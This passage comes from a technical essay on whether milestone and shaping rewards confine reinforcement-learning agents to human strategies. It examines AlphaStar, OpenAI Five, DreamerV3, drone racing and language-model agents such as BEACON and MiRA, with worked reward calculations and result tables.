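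Imitation accounts for most of the improvement. The imitation network and the penalty raised the rating from 149 to 1,400, and the strategy statistics added the last 140 points, a tenth of the total gain. By the paper's rating formula, a 140-point advantage means winning about six games in ten. It is unclear how much of that gain came from the strategy reward, because "Statistics", the paper's label for the last step, could mean the z input, the reward for following it, or both.

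The imitation penalty added 380 points even though it discouraged every departure from human play. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) suggests that it helped because ordinary reinforcement learning concentrates on strategies that are easier to improve. The agent then practises the others less, so they appear weaker than they are, and it eventually abandons them. The penalty kept those other strategies in use. Similarly, in the first AlphaGo, outcome reward narrowed the choice of moves, while human data kept it broad.

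However, these results were probably biased in favour of human data. The test opponents had all learned from human games, and some specialised in openings the researchers had picked, so an agent that had studied human openings was better prepared to meet them. The runs were also too short to show whether an agent without human data would eventually have caught up, as Richard Sutton's argument implies.

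The full system also got variety from extra agents called exploiters, which DeepMind trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the whole group of opponents. In the simplified tests, exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,824, twice the gain from the strategy statistics. They did this by defeating main agents that had particular weaknesses, though the exploiters too had started from the imitation network and periodically returned to it.

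### Did AlphaStar play like a person?

After 44 days of training, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of the European server's roughly 90,000 active players with each of the three races, so perhaps 180 players were still ahead. The network trained only to imitate human games had ranked above 84%. AlphaStar therefore became much stronger than most of the people it had learned from, but it didn't show that it could beat the best. To keep the games fair, DeepMind limited how fast it could act and how much of the map it could see at once.

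Professional players thought AlphaStar's strategies were new. Diego Schwimer called them "entirely its own" and said they made him question how much of the game professionals had really explored. Grzegorz Komincz also saw it develop strategies unlike those of human players. These are informed opinions, but DeepMind chose which ones to publish, and we can't tell from them how often AlphaStar used an unfamiliar strategy or whether that was why it won.

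Some evidence suggests that human data also limited AlphaStar. The game's interface let it select any set of units anywhere on the map, which people can do less flexibly. Vinyals and colleagues report that AlphaStar didn't seem to exploit this ability, and they attribute this to what it had learned from human play. An agent can apparently invent new strategies and still keep human habits in how it carries them out. AlphaStar's habits probably came from imitation, since the strategy reward concerned only what it built.

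### What OpenAI rewarded in Dota 2

OpenAI took nearly the opposite approach with OpenAI Five, which learned without imitating human games but received many milestone rewards. In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes fight across a map, and a team wins by destroying the ancient, a structure in the other team's base. Each hero makes about 20,000 decisions in a typical game. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) reports that the researchers listed events that players generally consider good or bad, and set the reward weights once, at the start of the project, based on their own familiarity with the game. The main rewards were as follows.

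| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5, depending on the tower |
| Damaging the ancient | Up to 5 |
| Gaining the Aegis, an item that revives a dead hero | 5 |
| Gaining 1,000 gold | 6 |
| Gaining 1,000 experience points | 2 |
| Losing a hero | −1 |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6, on top of the reward for the gold and experience it brings |

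Damaging the ancient is an unavoidable milestone because the game ends when an ancient falls. But no rule requires a team to kill an enemy hero or take the Aegis, so a strategy could succeed without earning those rewards.

OpenAI reduced every reward except the one for winning as the game went on, multiplying each by 0.6 raised to the power T/10 after T minutes. Before this reduction, destroying a barracks was worth more than winning the game. At 20 minutes it was worth about 2.2, while a win was still worth 5.

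Discounting had a larger effect. Berner and colleagues describe the discount by a horizon H, and a reward t seconds away counts for roughly e^(−t/H) of its full value. During training they lengthened H from 60 seconds to 840. For a win ten minutes away, this changes the value from

5 × e^(−600/60) ≈ 0.0002

to

5 × e^(−600/840) ≈ 2.4

Early in training, the final result had almost no influence on the agent until the last few minutes of a game, and the agent learned mainly from the milestones. The longer horizon gave winning much more influence, but it also gave more weight to distant milestones, so OpenAI never withdrew the milestones completely.

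Berner and colleagues modelled these rewards loosely on potential-based shaping, but point out that its guarantees don't apply. For example, a hero keeps its reward for collecting gold even after spending or losing the gold, whereas it would lose the reward under a potential based on current gold. OpenAI also subtracted the opposing team's average reward from each hero's own, so that two teams couldn't both gain by collecting gold peacefully.

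OpenAI also restricted the agent outside the reward, using hand-written scripts that set which items a hero bought and the order in which it improved its abilities. These scripts confined the agent more strictly than any milestone, because it couldn't depart from them even if doing so would win more games. Berner and colleagues believe the agent could have played better without the scripts, but they left them in place because it was already superhuman.

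A human-designed penalty may have broadened the agent's play. At the start of each training game, OpenAI randomly assigned each hero to certain lanes, the main paths across the map, and penalised it for leaving them before a random time. This made the agent practise many arrangements of heroes when it might otherwise have settled on one.

### Did OpenAI Five find its own way to play?

In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against members of the public. The games allowed only 17 of Dota's 117 heroes and left out a few items.

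OpenAI Five's style was partly human. Early in training, it preferred large group fights and recovered poorly if it fell behind. Berner and colleagues report that it later played more like people, for example by concentrating resources on its strongest heroes. But it moved heroes around the map more often than people do, attacked with badly wounded heroes when the risk was worthwhile, and used powerful abilities that people tend to save. The researchers suspect that the milestone rewards influenced this style, but they didn't test this.

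An earlier version had already found a strategy that professionals had adopted only a few years before, which was to give up the part of the map that was easiest for it to defend in exchange for control of the corresponding part on the opponent's side. OpenAI (2018) also reports that the agent gave early gold and experience to support heroes, who usually have low priority. According to the commentator William Lee, known as Blitz, the company's earlier agent for one-against-one games played so fast that human players changed their style to keep up. That agent had received rewards for kills and other intermediate events. Lee also advised OpenAI, so he isn't entirely independent, but professionals would have had little to learn from an agent limited to human strategies.

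OpenAI Five eventually leveled off, probably because OpenAI had repeatedly changed the agent and its environment during ten months of training and adapted the old network to each change. That would make it different from the plateau that Sutton describes. When the team trained a second agent from scratch with the final design and the same kind of reward, it won over 98% of its games against the first. The second agent trained for two months and was still improving when the team stopped. OpenAI also attributes its 2019 victories, after defeats by professional teams in 2018, to eight times as much training computation. So the agent kept benefiting from more computation while learning from milestones.

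### Dota with only wins and losses

OpenAI tried removing the milestones in two smaller experiments. In the one-against-one game, an agent rewarded only according to whether it won or lost reached a rating of 70 on TrueSkill, a scale similar to Elo, which OpenAI considered semi-professional level. The best agent with milestone rewards reached 90. The agent without milestones learned about ten times more slowly and levelled off for a while midway through training.

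In the five-against-five game, an agent trained only on wins and losses reached a rating of 155 on a separate TrueSkill scale, well above the 100 of OpenAI's hand-written program. It again learned much more slowly than an agent with the full reward. Berner and colleagues noticed that it played less effectively early in a game but had learned to coordinate fights towards the end. That makes sense for such an agent, since late actions are more closely connected to the result than early ones.

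The five-against-five comparison of the two rewards isn't entirely fair, because OpenAI also changed the horizon, from three minutes with milestones to an hour without them. With a three-minute horizon, the final result would have counted for almost nothing during most of the game. Both experiments show that an agent can learn Dota from wins and losses alone. Neither shows any sign that the milestones capped performance, but both were much smaller than OpenAI's main training run.

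Creep blocking is a more specific example of a milestone that an agent could do without. In this technique, a hero walks in front of its own side's soldiers to slow them down. OpenAI had used a special reward to teach it to the one-against-one agent. Later, a team member left a two-against-two agent training while he went on holiday. After this longer training, the agent had learned to block creeps without that reward, though the reward may have saved time.

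### Are Minecraft's milestones unavoidable?

Minecraft is an open-ended game in which players gather materials and make tools from them. To get a diamond, an agent normally has to complete a long series of smaller tasks. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes DreamerV3, which learns a model of the game and uses it to practise on imagined sequences of events. It was the first program to collect diamonds from scratch without human recordings or a series of practice tasks designed for the game. DreamerV3 found diamonds reliably, while the other algorithms in the comparison got as far as an iron pickaxe.

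Hafner and colleagues call the rewards sparse, though descriptions of the task usually list twelve rewarded items, from the first log to the diamond. The rules of the ordinary game, rather than human habit, make most of these items necessary. A player needs an iron pickaxe or a better one to mine a diamond. Making an iron pickaxe requires sticks, a crafting table and smelted iron. Smelting requires a furnace, which the player makes from stone mined with a simpler pickaxe. An agent that makes its own tools can hardly avoid these steps.

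But Minecraft also places tools and diamonds in some treasure chests. If a world contains such chests, an agent could search for them and skip much of the chain, but it would miss the rewards for the items it skipped. The items in the chain are therefore not needed for every way of getting a diamond.

DreamerV3's success doesn't show whether the item rewards discouraged other routes, because the experiment compared learning algorithms rather than reward schemes and measured which items the agents obtained, not how. According to *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), a later version, Dreamer 4, relied on recorded play and obtained diamonds without acting in the game during training.

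### Following a planned path in drone racing

A racing drone has to fly through a series of gates in a fixed order as quickly as possible. Engineers commonly divide this problem in two. A planner first calculates a fast path, which specifies where the drone should be and how it should be moving at each moment, and a controller then keeps the drone close to the plan. Song, Romero and colleagues (2023), in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, compared two systems of this kind with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning on progress towards the gates. At each step, the network received the reward

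r = d(before) − d(now) − 0.01‖ω‖

where d is the distance to the centre of the next gate and ‖ω‖ is how fast the drone is rotating. It also received 10 for finishing and −10 for a collision.

Of the two planned systems, trajectory tracking follows both the path and its timing, while contouring control follows the path but can adjust the timing. The table gives average lap times and the share of successful flights.

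| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Gate progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulator | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic simulator | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

The planned path produced the fastest laps in the simple simulator, which used the same physical model as the planner. The path was a disadvantage when the drone behaved differently from the model.

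The systems differ in both goal and method, so Song and colleagues also tested the effect of each separately. They first used reinforcement learning to train a network to follow the planned path. It did so less closely than the conventional controller, so reinforcement learning was not simply better at optimising. They then used the same learning algorithm to train one network on each goal. Both networks flew well in the simple simulator, but in the realistic one the network trained to follow the path failed, while the network trained on gate progress passed every gate.

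Song and colleagues conclude that the planned path limited the responses the controller could learn. If a weakening battery makes the drone late to a turn, it may cut the corner to catch up and crash into the gate, because its reward depends on how close it is to its planned position at that moment. A drone rewarded for progress through the gates has no schedule to keep, so it can take the best route from wherever it is.

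This is good evidence that a reward can limit an agent by prescribing its route. But the route was calculated by a computer rather than taken from human pilots, and it specified far more than a few milestones would. The better reward also used milestones. It was given for progress towards the gates, which the rules of the race require the drone to pass through, and it left the drone free to choose its path between them.

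The drone trained on gate progress then raced against Alex Vanover, Thomas Bitmatta and Marvin Schaepper, who had all won major championships. Each pilot had a week to practise on the course, while the drone's network had trained for ten minutes in simulation. The drone set the fastest lap times and was more consistent than any of the pilots. Its path was also shorter overall than theirs and passed closer to the edges of the gates.

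Some of this difference came from better equipment. A motion-capture system gave the drone its almost exact position, and the drone could respond faster than the pilots. Song and colleagues note that this precision let it leave smaller margins at the gates. The pilots may have known that a tighter line would be faster but been unable to fly it safely. So the drone outperformed the pilots, but it may not have discovered an idea that people had missed.

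### Progress rewards on courses with obstacles

The kind of progress reward that left Song's drone free to choose its route can become a problem when the direct route to a gate is blocked. Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, placed obstacles so that a drone had to move away from the next gate before reaching it. They argue that a progress reward discourages this detour.

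A drone that completes the detour recovers the reward it lost by retreating. Suppose the gate is 10 metres away. Flying straight there earns 10. If the drone first has to retreat 2 metres, it loses 2 and then gains 12, so without discounting it earns the same total, which is much better than the zero it would earn by hovering in place. But the loss comes first, as with the unused door in the building, and a drone that is still learning may turn back or crash before it reaches the gain.

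Pasumarti and colleagues removed the progress reward and trained two drones against each other. A drone earned 10 for passing a gate while leading, 5 for passing one while behind, and 50 for completing a lap first, with small penalties for crashing and rapid rotation. They describe this as rewarding drones for winning, but much of the reward still comes from gates. On a six-gate course, a drone that leads throughout the lap earns 60 for the gates and 50 for the lap. The experiment therefore shows what happens when the reward for distance is removed but milestones remain.

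They also trained drones alone with each kind of reward. The table gives the average lap time and the share of three-lap runs that each drone completed.

| Course | Progress reward | Gate and lap rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Figure-of-eight | 4.76 s, 100% | 5.29 s, 100% |
| Figure-of-eight with obstacles | 0% | 5.72 s, 98% |
| Complex | 5.68 s, 98% | 6.42 s, 94% |
| Complex with obstacles | 0% | 10.08 s, 0% |

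On the open courses, drones trained with the progress reward were faster than those trained with the gate and lap rewards, but they never completed a lap when there were obstacles. The gate and lap rewards were enough for the figure-of-eight course with obstacles, though on the complex course with obstacles the drone completed only a few individual laps. A designer who had tested only open courses would therefore have chosen the progress reward and missed its failure with obstacles.

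Training against an opponent made up for the missing guidance. Drones trained this way with the gate and lap rewards won 91% of their simulated races on average, across all four courses and all the other training methods. On the courses without obstacles, they beat drones trained alone with the progress reward in all 50 races on the figure-of-eight course and in 42 of 50 on the complex one. They also raced successfully on the courses with obstacles. Adding an opponent to training with the progress reward didn't help, even with a further reward for overtaking, and those drones still failed when there were obstacles. The drones therefore needed both an opponent and a reward that didn't prescribe a route.

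The advantage was less consistent with real drones. On the figure-of-eight course, the competitively trained drone had the same average win rate as the drone trained alone on progress, although it won their direct races. It drew all three races against a weaker drone whose erratic flying hadn't appeared in its training. On the complex course, it won two of three races against the progress-trained drone and drew the other after a collision. With only three races for each pair, these results are tentative.

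Pasumarti and colleagues also looked for changes in strategy. In simulation, a drone reached 9.9 metres per second against an active opponent, but no more than 8.7 after the opponent crashed and the drone no longer needed to take risks. In a real race, a leading drone flew wide into a gate and forced its opponent to the outside, where the opponent hit the frame. The drones learned to block opponents and to slow down when safely ahead, as human racers do, without being rewarded for either.

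## Do language-model agents need milestones, and for how long?

A drone that starts with random movements has to learn everything from its rewards, but a language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about how people do things, so it may sometimes succeed before any reinforcement learning. In two 2026 studies of household and web tasks, small models improved with outcome reward alone, in one case from a success rate near zero. They improved more in the same amount of training when they also received milestone rewards. The studies provide much less evidence on whether the milestones changed how the agents succeeded. The clearest experiment on withdrawing an intermediate reward used partial credit instead of milestones.

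### How BEACON divides up an attempt

ALFWorld is a text simulation of household chores. The agent reads descriptions of rooms and types commands to find objects, heat or clean them, and put them away. It earns a reward only if it completes the chore. In *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on these chores. Throughout training, 39% to 47% of attempts completed at least one milestone and then failed. These attempts received zero reward, the same as attempts that completed no milestones.

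GRPO also gives every action in an attempt the same advantage, so picking up the right mug counts as good if the agent goes on to succeed and as bad if it later gets lost. At the worst point in training, more than 40% of the actions that recurred in the same situation had a positive advantage in one attempt and a negative one in another.

Their method, BEACON, deals with both problems in five steps.

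1. A hand-written detector looks for milestones in the environment's responses, such as a message that the agent has picked up an object or finished heating it.
2. BEACON splits the attempt at those points. An attempt that reaches three milestones has three completed segments and a remainder.
3. Each step in a completed segment earns R × 0.95ⁿ, where R is the milestone reward and n is the number of steps still to go before the milestone. Steps in the remainder earn nothing.
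4. From each step's reward, BEACON subtracts the average reward per step in the same segment, taken over all attempts that got that far.
5. It adds the result, multiplied by a weight λ, to GRPO's usual advantage for the final outcome. Wang, Yan and colleagues set λ to 1.

Suppose two attempts pick up a mug, one after 4 steps and the other after 10, and R is 1. The quick attempt averages 0.927 per step and the slow one 0.803, and the mean of the two is 0.865. The step that picks up the mug then gets 1 − 0.865 = 0.135 in both attempts. The first step gets −0.008 in the quick attempt and −0.235 in the slow one. Nothing that happens after the pick-up affects these numbers, so a later mistake lowers only the part of the advantage that comes from the final outcome.

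BEACON's segment comparison confines an agent less than a plain milestone bonus does under GRPO. With the bonus, GRPO penalises successful attempts that skip an optional milestone. BEACON leaves those attempts out of the segment comparison, so they get no penalty. If the task has only one milestone, the segment advantages of the attempts that reach it average about zero. Training still pulls the agent somewhat towards milestones, because the last step before one almost always gets a positive advantage.

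BEACON can penalize an attempt more for skipping a milestone when there are several. As its formulas are written, BEACON numbers milestones in the order an attempt reaches them. If an attempt skips the first milestone and goes directly to the second, BEACON compares that longer path with the other attempts' shorter paths to the first milestone, which makes the attempt look slow.

The method also assumes that once an agent reaches a milestone, how it got there hardly matters. Wang, Yan and colleagues acknowledge that this holds only approximately when resources or time carry over from one segment to the next. Knowledge can carry over too. For example, an agent that has to find two mugs may open extra cupboards while looking for the first and notice the second. The segment comparison penalizes those extra steps, and only the outcome part of the advantage can reward the time saved later.

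### How much the milestones add

Wang, Yan and colleagues compared BEACON with GRPO and with GiGPO, an earlier method that uses no milestones. GiGPO finds states that several attempts at a task reached and compares the actions taken there. The table gives success rates on ALFWorld, on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and on ScienceWorld, where agents carry out virtual experiments. The last column is GiGPO's gain over GRPO as a share of BEACON's.

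| Model and tasks | GRPO | GiGPO | BEACON | Share of the gain without milestones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, long ALFWorld tasks | 53.5% | 79.5% | 92.9% | 66% |
| 1.5B, all ALFWorld tasks | 72.8% | 86.1% | 91.4% | 72% |
| 1.5B, WebShop | 56.8% | 65.0% | 75.6% | 44% |
| 1.5B, ScienceWorld | 21.1% | 25.8% | 45.3% | 19% |
| 7B, long ALFWorld tasks | 64.7% | 79.2% | 90.0% | 57% |

The 1.5B model started learning without milestones. Before training, it solved between 0% and 2% of the long ALFWorld tasks with two common styles of prompt, and GRPO raised this to 53.5% using only outcome reward. The model also trained on short tasks, and it could already solve 18% of these with the better prompt. At that rate, about four in five groups of eight attempts contain a success, compared with about one in seven at 2%. The model probably got its first useful feedback from the short tasks and applied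 what it learned to the long ones.

On the long tasks, GiGPO closes about two-thirds of the gap between GRPO and BEACON, or 26.0 of 39.4 points. Much of GRPO's weakness therefore came from giving every action the same credit, which a designer can fix without choosing any milestones. On ScienceWorld, however, GiGPO closes only about a fifth of the gap. Tasks there often take more than 30 steps, and the environment itself signals when the agent has reached a subgoal.

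The figures for long tasks are less certain than they look. They are identical to the figures for one of ALFWorld's six types of chore, in which the agent handles two objects. Wang, Yan and colleagues used one random seed and tested 128 attempts at a time. If these were spread evenly over the six types, about 21 involved two objects, and each one accounted for nearly five percentage points.

Part of BEACON's lead over GiGPO may also disappear with longer training. In *MileGPO*, Qian, Wu and colleagues (2026) present a method that infers milestones from the agent's own successful attempts. For comparison, they retrained GiGPO, which uses no milestones, with the same 1.5B model and found that it was still improving when training ended under its published settings. After they extended training to 300 updates, twice as many as in the BEACON experiments, GiGPO reached 90.2% on ALFWorld and 76.2%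 on WebShop, compared with BEACON's 91.4% and 75.6%. The comparison is loose because Qian and colleagues allowed more steps per attempt and may have tested on different tasks. BEACON might also have improved with longer training.

BEACON's milestones had to mark real progress, and they worked best alongside a signal for the final outcome. When Wang, Yan and colleagues split attempts at five arbitrary points instead, success on ALFWorld was 74.2%, barely above GRPO's 72.8%. When they kept the milestones but removed the outcome part of the advantage, success fell to 23.4%. They explain that the agent learned actions that reached milestones but led to failure later. On WebShop, where reaching the milestones is more closely correlated with buying the right product, the same change lowered success only from 75.6% to 67.9%.

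### Web agents with subgoals written by a language model

In *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues, Google DeepMind, March 2026), a language model writes the milestones. The agent works on websites built to resemble real ones, such as a discussion forum, a map and a shop's administration pages. Before each task, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model than the agent, reads the instruction, looks at the page and lists four subgoals. To find the total on an invoice, for example, the agent should go to the invoices section, search for the invoice, open it and read the total. These milestones are still human in origin, because people wrote the example subgoals given to Gemini, and Gemini learned about websites largely from people.

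Their training method, MiRA, turns the subgoals into a continuous measure of progress. A checker marks the steps at which successful attempts reached each subgoal, and the steps in between get intermediate values. With four subgoals, a step halfway between the first and the second has a progress of 0.375. A neural network P then learns to predict these values from the page and the agent's earlier actions. During reinforcement learning, each step earns

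r′ = r + 0.3 × [P(after) − P(before)]

where r is the outcome reward, 1 for success and 0 otherwise.

This resembles potential-based shaping, but it doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same. The agent keeps its final progress score instead of losing it at the end, and P changes as training continues. Without discounting, a successful attempt that starts at zero progress receives 1.3 if P scores it as complete, but only 1.15 if it takes an unfamiliar route that P scores as half complete. A failed attempt receives at most 0.3, so the agent has little reason to collect progress without finishing the task. It may still have a reason to prefer the familiar route.

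Wang, Gooding and colleagues noticed that successful attempts at the same task tend to share a sequence of key actions, such as opening a menu, finding a code repository and clicking "clone". P rates states along that sequence highly, which encourages the agent to repeat it. A learned measure of progress can therefore favour the usual way of doing a task even if nobody has written it down. The researchers argue that the agent still aims at real success, because a separate network learns to predict only final outcomes. That network helps keep the agent aimed at success, but it doesn't remove the difference in reward between two successful routes.

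They trained Gemma 3, an open model with 12 billion parameters, and tested it on 165 tasks.

| Stage or method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 before any training on web tasks | 6.4% |
| After imitating demonstrations | 30.9% |
| Then reinforcement learning with DigiRL, without subgoals | 33.3% |
| Then reinforcement learning with WebRL, without subgoals | 35.1% |
| Then MiRA without P | About 35% |
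| Then full MiRA | 43.0% |

The paper's abstract reports an improvement from 6.4% to 43.0%, but two-thirds of it came from imitation, before any milestone reward. The fairest comparison is between MiRA with and without P, which differ by about 8 points, or about 13 of the 165 tasks. The gains also varied between websites. On the code-hosting site, MiRA solved 56.7% of tasks and WebRL 43.3%, while on the map site both solved 30.8%.

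MiRA's agent got stuck partway in about 21% of its attempts, compared with about 33% for the agent that had only imitated demonstrations. But it more often stopped on the wrong page or with the wrong answer, in about 31% of attempts. Wang, Gooding and colleagues saw this in all their trained agents and attribute it to the high reward for finishing successfully, which inclines an agent to stop before it is sure. Subgoals that mostly describe which page to reach would do little to correct this tendency.

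Subgoals can also help without being part of the reward. When Wang, Gooding and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro its own list of subgoals during a task and had it check them off, its success rate rose from 23.0% to 32.1%. This involved no training, so anyone who suspects that the list limits the agent can remove it without leaving any effect on the model.

### Success rates without routes

Both studies measured how often agents succeeded, not how many different strategies they used to succeed. The agents with milestones were ahead when training ended, which is good evidence that milestones did not cap performance within that training. But the studies barely tested whether milestones limit the strategies agents find.

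BEACON's agent succeeded 91.4% of the time, compared with 43% for a copy trained to imitate a set of model solutions. Wang, Yan and colleagues cite this as evidence that their agent found strategies superior to those in the solutions. But the higher score doesn't show that the agent does the chores in a different way, because the model solutions all complete the task. An imitator fails when a small error puts it in a situation the solutions don't cover, and reinforcement learning gives an agent practice at recovering from such errors.

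They also tracked entropy, a measure of how random the agent's choices are. It fell steadily under BEACON and stayed high under GRPO. Milestones may have reduced the variety of routes, but an agent also chooses less randomly once it has learned what to do, and the GRPO agent was failing more often. Separating these explanations would require sorting the successful attempts by route.

ALFWorld's milestones probably rule out very few strategies. An agent that has to put a heated potato on the table can hardly avoid picking it up and heating it, and the agent can still choose where to search and in what order. WebShop's milestones are more likely to be optional. Its detector rewards moves between pages that bring the agent closer to the target product, but the agent could reach the same product through a different search.

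The web agent can succeed without completing every subgoal. Wang, Gooding and colleagues found that attempts that completed all the subgoals succeeded 79% of the time, but only 60% of successful attempts had completed them all. In the other 40% or so, the checker found at least one subgoal missing. Some of those may be the checker's mistakes, but the researchers say the agent occasionally found valid paths around a subgoal.

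The agent in that check had already trained with MiRA, whose milestone rewards had evidently not forced it onto a single route. This is the best evidence in either study against a strict limit on strategy. The same figure for an agent trained without P would be more informative. If 60% of that agent's successes skipped a subgoal, MiRA would have removed a good part of the variety, and if 40% did, it would have removed none.

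MiRA's results with repeated attempts support the same conclusion. After six rounds of training, its pass@8, the share of tasks solved at least once in eight attempts, was 7.5 points higher than that of the version without subgoals. An agent that had given up useful methods might solve fewer tasks, because its eight attempts would all fail in the same way. But pass@8 doesn't measure how many different methods an agent uses, so an agent could lose a method it doesn't currently need without lowering its score.

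### A hundred steps of partial credit

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, tested what happens when an intermediate reward stops. They used programming puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game about sorting robots. Each robot carries a tape of coloured symbols. A program reads the tape from the front, removing one symbol at a time, and accepts or rejects the robot. In the family of puzzles they studied most closely, the program must accept a tape if it contains a particular sequence anywhere, such as blue, red, red, red. Sun and colleagues invented both the puzzles and the programming language, so the model could not have seen the solutions.

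The model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts each. Sun and colleagues then trained it with GRPO on 742 puzzles under three reward schemes.

| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 if the program passes every test, otherwise 0 | No progress |
| The share of tests passed | Early progress that levels off after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test |
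| The share of tests passed for about 100 steps, then 1 or 0 | Fewer than 1% of programs pass every test for about 450 more steps, then a sudden rise to nearly 100% |

The first scheme failed because GRPO provides no learning signal when every attempt in a group scores zero. The warm-up with partial credit made complete solutions slightly less rare, though the model was still not good at the puzzles. Each training step included 768 attempts, 16 at each of 48 puzzles. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, there are about three successes every four steps, which is enough for pass/fail reward to begin working.

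It is less obvious why the model didn't reach full solutions while it was still receiving partial credit. The reason may be that partial credit rewards near misses almost as much as successes. Suppose that in a group of 16 programs, one passes every test, five pass 90% of them and ten pass half. Under partial credit, GRPO gives the full solution an advantage of 1.7, the near misses 1.2 each and the rest −0.8 each. Together, the five near misses influence training far more than the single success. Under pass/fail reward, the full solution gets 3.9 and each of the others −0.26, so training starts to push the model away from programs that are only nearly right.

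Sun and colleagues didn't isolate the cause, and the long flat period makes the comparison harder to interpret. If a run can look stuck for 450 steps and then suddenly succeed, a run with partial credit would need at least that much extra time before anyone could conclude that it had stopped improving for good. A designer who didn't know that the staged run would succeed might well have given up on it too. At the speed Sun and colleagues report, 450 steps took more than a day on 16 high-end processors.

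The warm-up also worked in two other cases, but not in a third. Nemotron-14B, a larger model from a different model family, went through the same long plateau and sudden rise on these puzzles. On a related puzzle family that Qwen3-4B could already solve occasionally, training was faster and steadier after 100 steps of partial credit than with pass/fail reward from the start. On a harder puzzle family, where programs must add symbols to the beginning of the tape, the share of tests passed rose a little, but no program passed them all.

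Easier puzzles could replace the partial-credit warm-up, but only if they were the right ones. Sun and colleagues first trained the model on basic puzzles and then on one of two intermediate families of about equal difficulty. The model went on to master the target family after practising on pattern-matching puzzles, but not after practising on puzzles that treated the tape as a binary number. With partial credit, a designer doesn't need to know in advance which easier tasks teach the right skill.

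Sun and colleagues' sample solutions suggest that reinforcement learning taught the model to carry out a familiar strategy correctly, which it had never managed before, though they present the result as evidence that reinforcement learning can discover new strategies. Before training, the model already had the right general idea, a program that keeps track of how much of the sequence it has seen so far. But the program rejected the robot as soon as a symbol didn't fit, so it would reject a robot whose tape had the right sequence later on. The trained model's program uses the same idea, but when a symbol doesn't fit, it goes back to an earlier point in the sequence and continues reading.

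### Why partial credit is different from a milestone

Partial credit depends only on which tests the finished program passes, so it doesn't favor any particular route to a solution. In these puzzles, the model also writes each program in a single response, so there are no intermediate actions in an environment for a milestone to reward. The experiment shows that a temporary reward can get learning started and that the model can then do without it, but it doesn't show that an agent can recover a route that a milestone reward taught it to avoid.

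Partial credit can still favour the wrong method. Suppose one way of writing the program always passes 80% of the tests, while another passes all of them half the time and 20% the other half. Partial credit gives the first method 0.8 on average and the second 0.6. Pass/fail reward gives them 0 and 0.5. Training on partial credit for too long could therefore steer a model away from the only method that ever solves the puzzle. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, the model trained on partial credit for only about 100 steps, and the puzzles may not have had two such methods.

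Removing the milestones immediately corrects what the reward favours, but an agent that has learned from them takes longer to change its habits. While milestones are rewarded, the bug-fixing agent learns to work carefully and rarely uses the rollback, even though the rollback succeeds more often. Once the milestone rewards stop, the rollback earns more reward, but the agent can discover this only from the few attempts in which it still uses the rollback.

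The delay depends heavily on how rare the better method has become. In a simple model, one number sets the odds between the two methods, and each update moves it in proportion to the expected gain. To reach the point of using the rollback half the time, an agent that uses it in one attempt in a thousand then needs about 75 times as much training as one that uses it in one attempt in ten. In practice, an agent might stop sampling the rare method altogether. A designer who wants to keep other routes available should therefore withdraw milestones while the agent still takes those routes fairly often.

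Withdrawing milestones too early brings back the original problem of too few successes. With groups of 16 attempts, a success rate of 5% gives a mixture of successes and failures in 56% of groups, and a rate of 10% does so in 81%. A designer could comfortably withdraw the milestones at that point. Sun and colleagues withdrew them when the rate was still below 1%, and the model eventually succeeded, so a designer who can wait a long time may be able to withdraw them much earlier.

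### Switching off, fading out and small weights

A designer can also lower the milestone reward gradually, which is known as annealing, or keep it small from the beginning. With annealing, nobody has to pick the right moment for a sudden switch. Under standard GRPO, however, neither approach weakens the push towards the milestone route when every attempt in a group succeeds. GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, so even a tiny bonus then has as much effect as a large one.

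| Way of weakening the milestones | Effect under GRPO when every attempt succeeds | Closest test |
|---|---|---|
| Switching them off | No preference for the milestone route | Sun and colleagues, with partial credit |
| Fading them out | Full preference until the bonus is zero | Wang, Gooding and colleagues suggest it as future work |
| Keeping them small | Full preference for as long as training lasts | Wang, Gooding and colleagues, with a weight of 0.3 and a different algorithm |
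| Paying them only to failed attempts | No preference | Clay and colleagues, on one maths problem |

Fading works as intended if the algorithm doesn't rescale the bonus. BEACON divides only the outcome part of its advantage by the spread, so lowering λ weakens the milestones, and at λ = 0 it becomes ordinary GRPO. Wang, Yan and colleagues compared agents trained with λ at 1 with agents that never had the segment rewards. Lowering λ from 1 to 0 during a run would show whether an agent keeps its 91.4% once the milestones are gone, and whether it then finds shorter routes.

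MiRA's algorithm doesn't compare attempts within a group, so its weight of 0.3 directly limits the influence of P. Wang, Gooding and colleagues tried weights between 0.1 and 0.8 and chose the one with the highest success rate on a separate set of tasks, provided that the shaping didn't overwhelm the outcome reward. This procedure would reject a smaller weight that gave slightly fewer successes, even if it also gave a greater variety of routes. The researchers propose that designers gradually withdraw subgoals so that the final agent depends on the real objective.

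A designer can also use fewer milestones. When Wang, Yan and colleagues made BEACON miss half of its milestones, it still succeeded on 82.8% of ALFWorld tasks, 10 percentage points more than GRPO. They dropped milestones without considering whether the agent needed them. A designer worried about confining the agent to human strategies could instead drop the milestones that look optional and keep those that every solution needs, such as picking up the object. The agent would lose some early guidance, but the designer would have fewer milestones to remove later.

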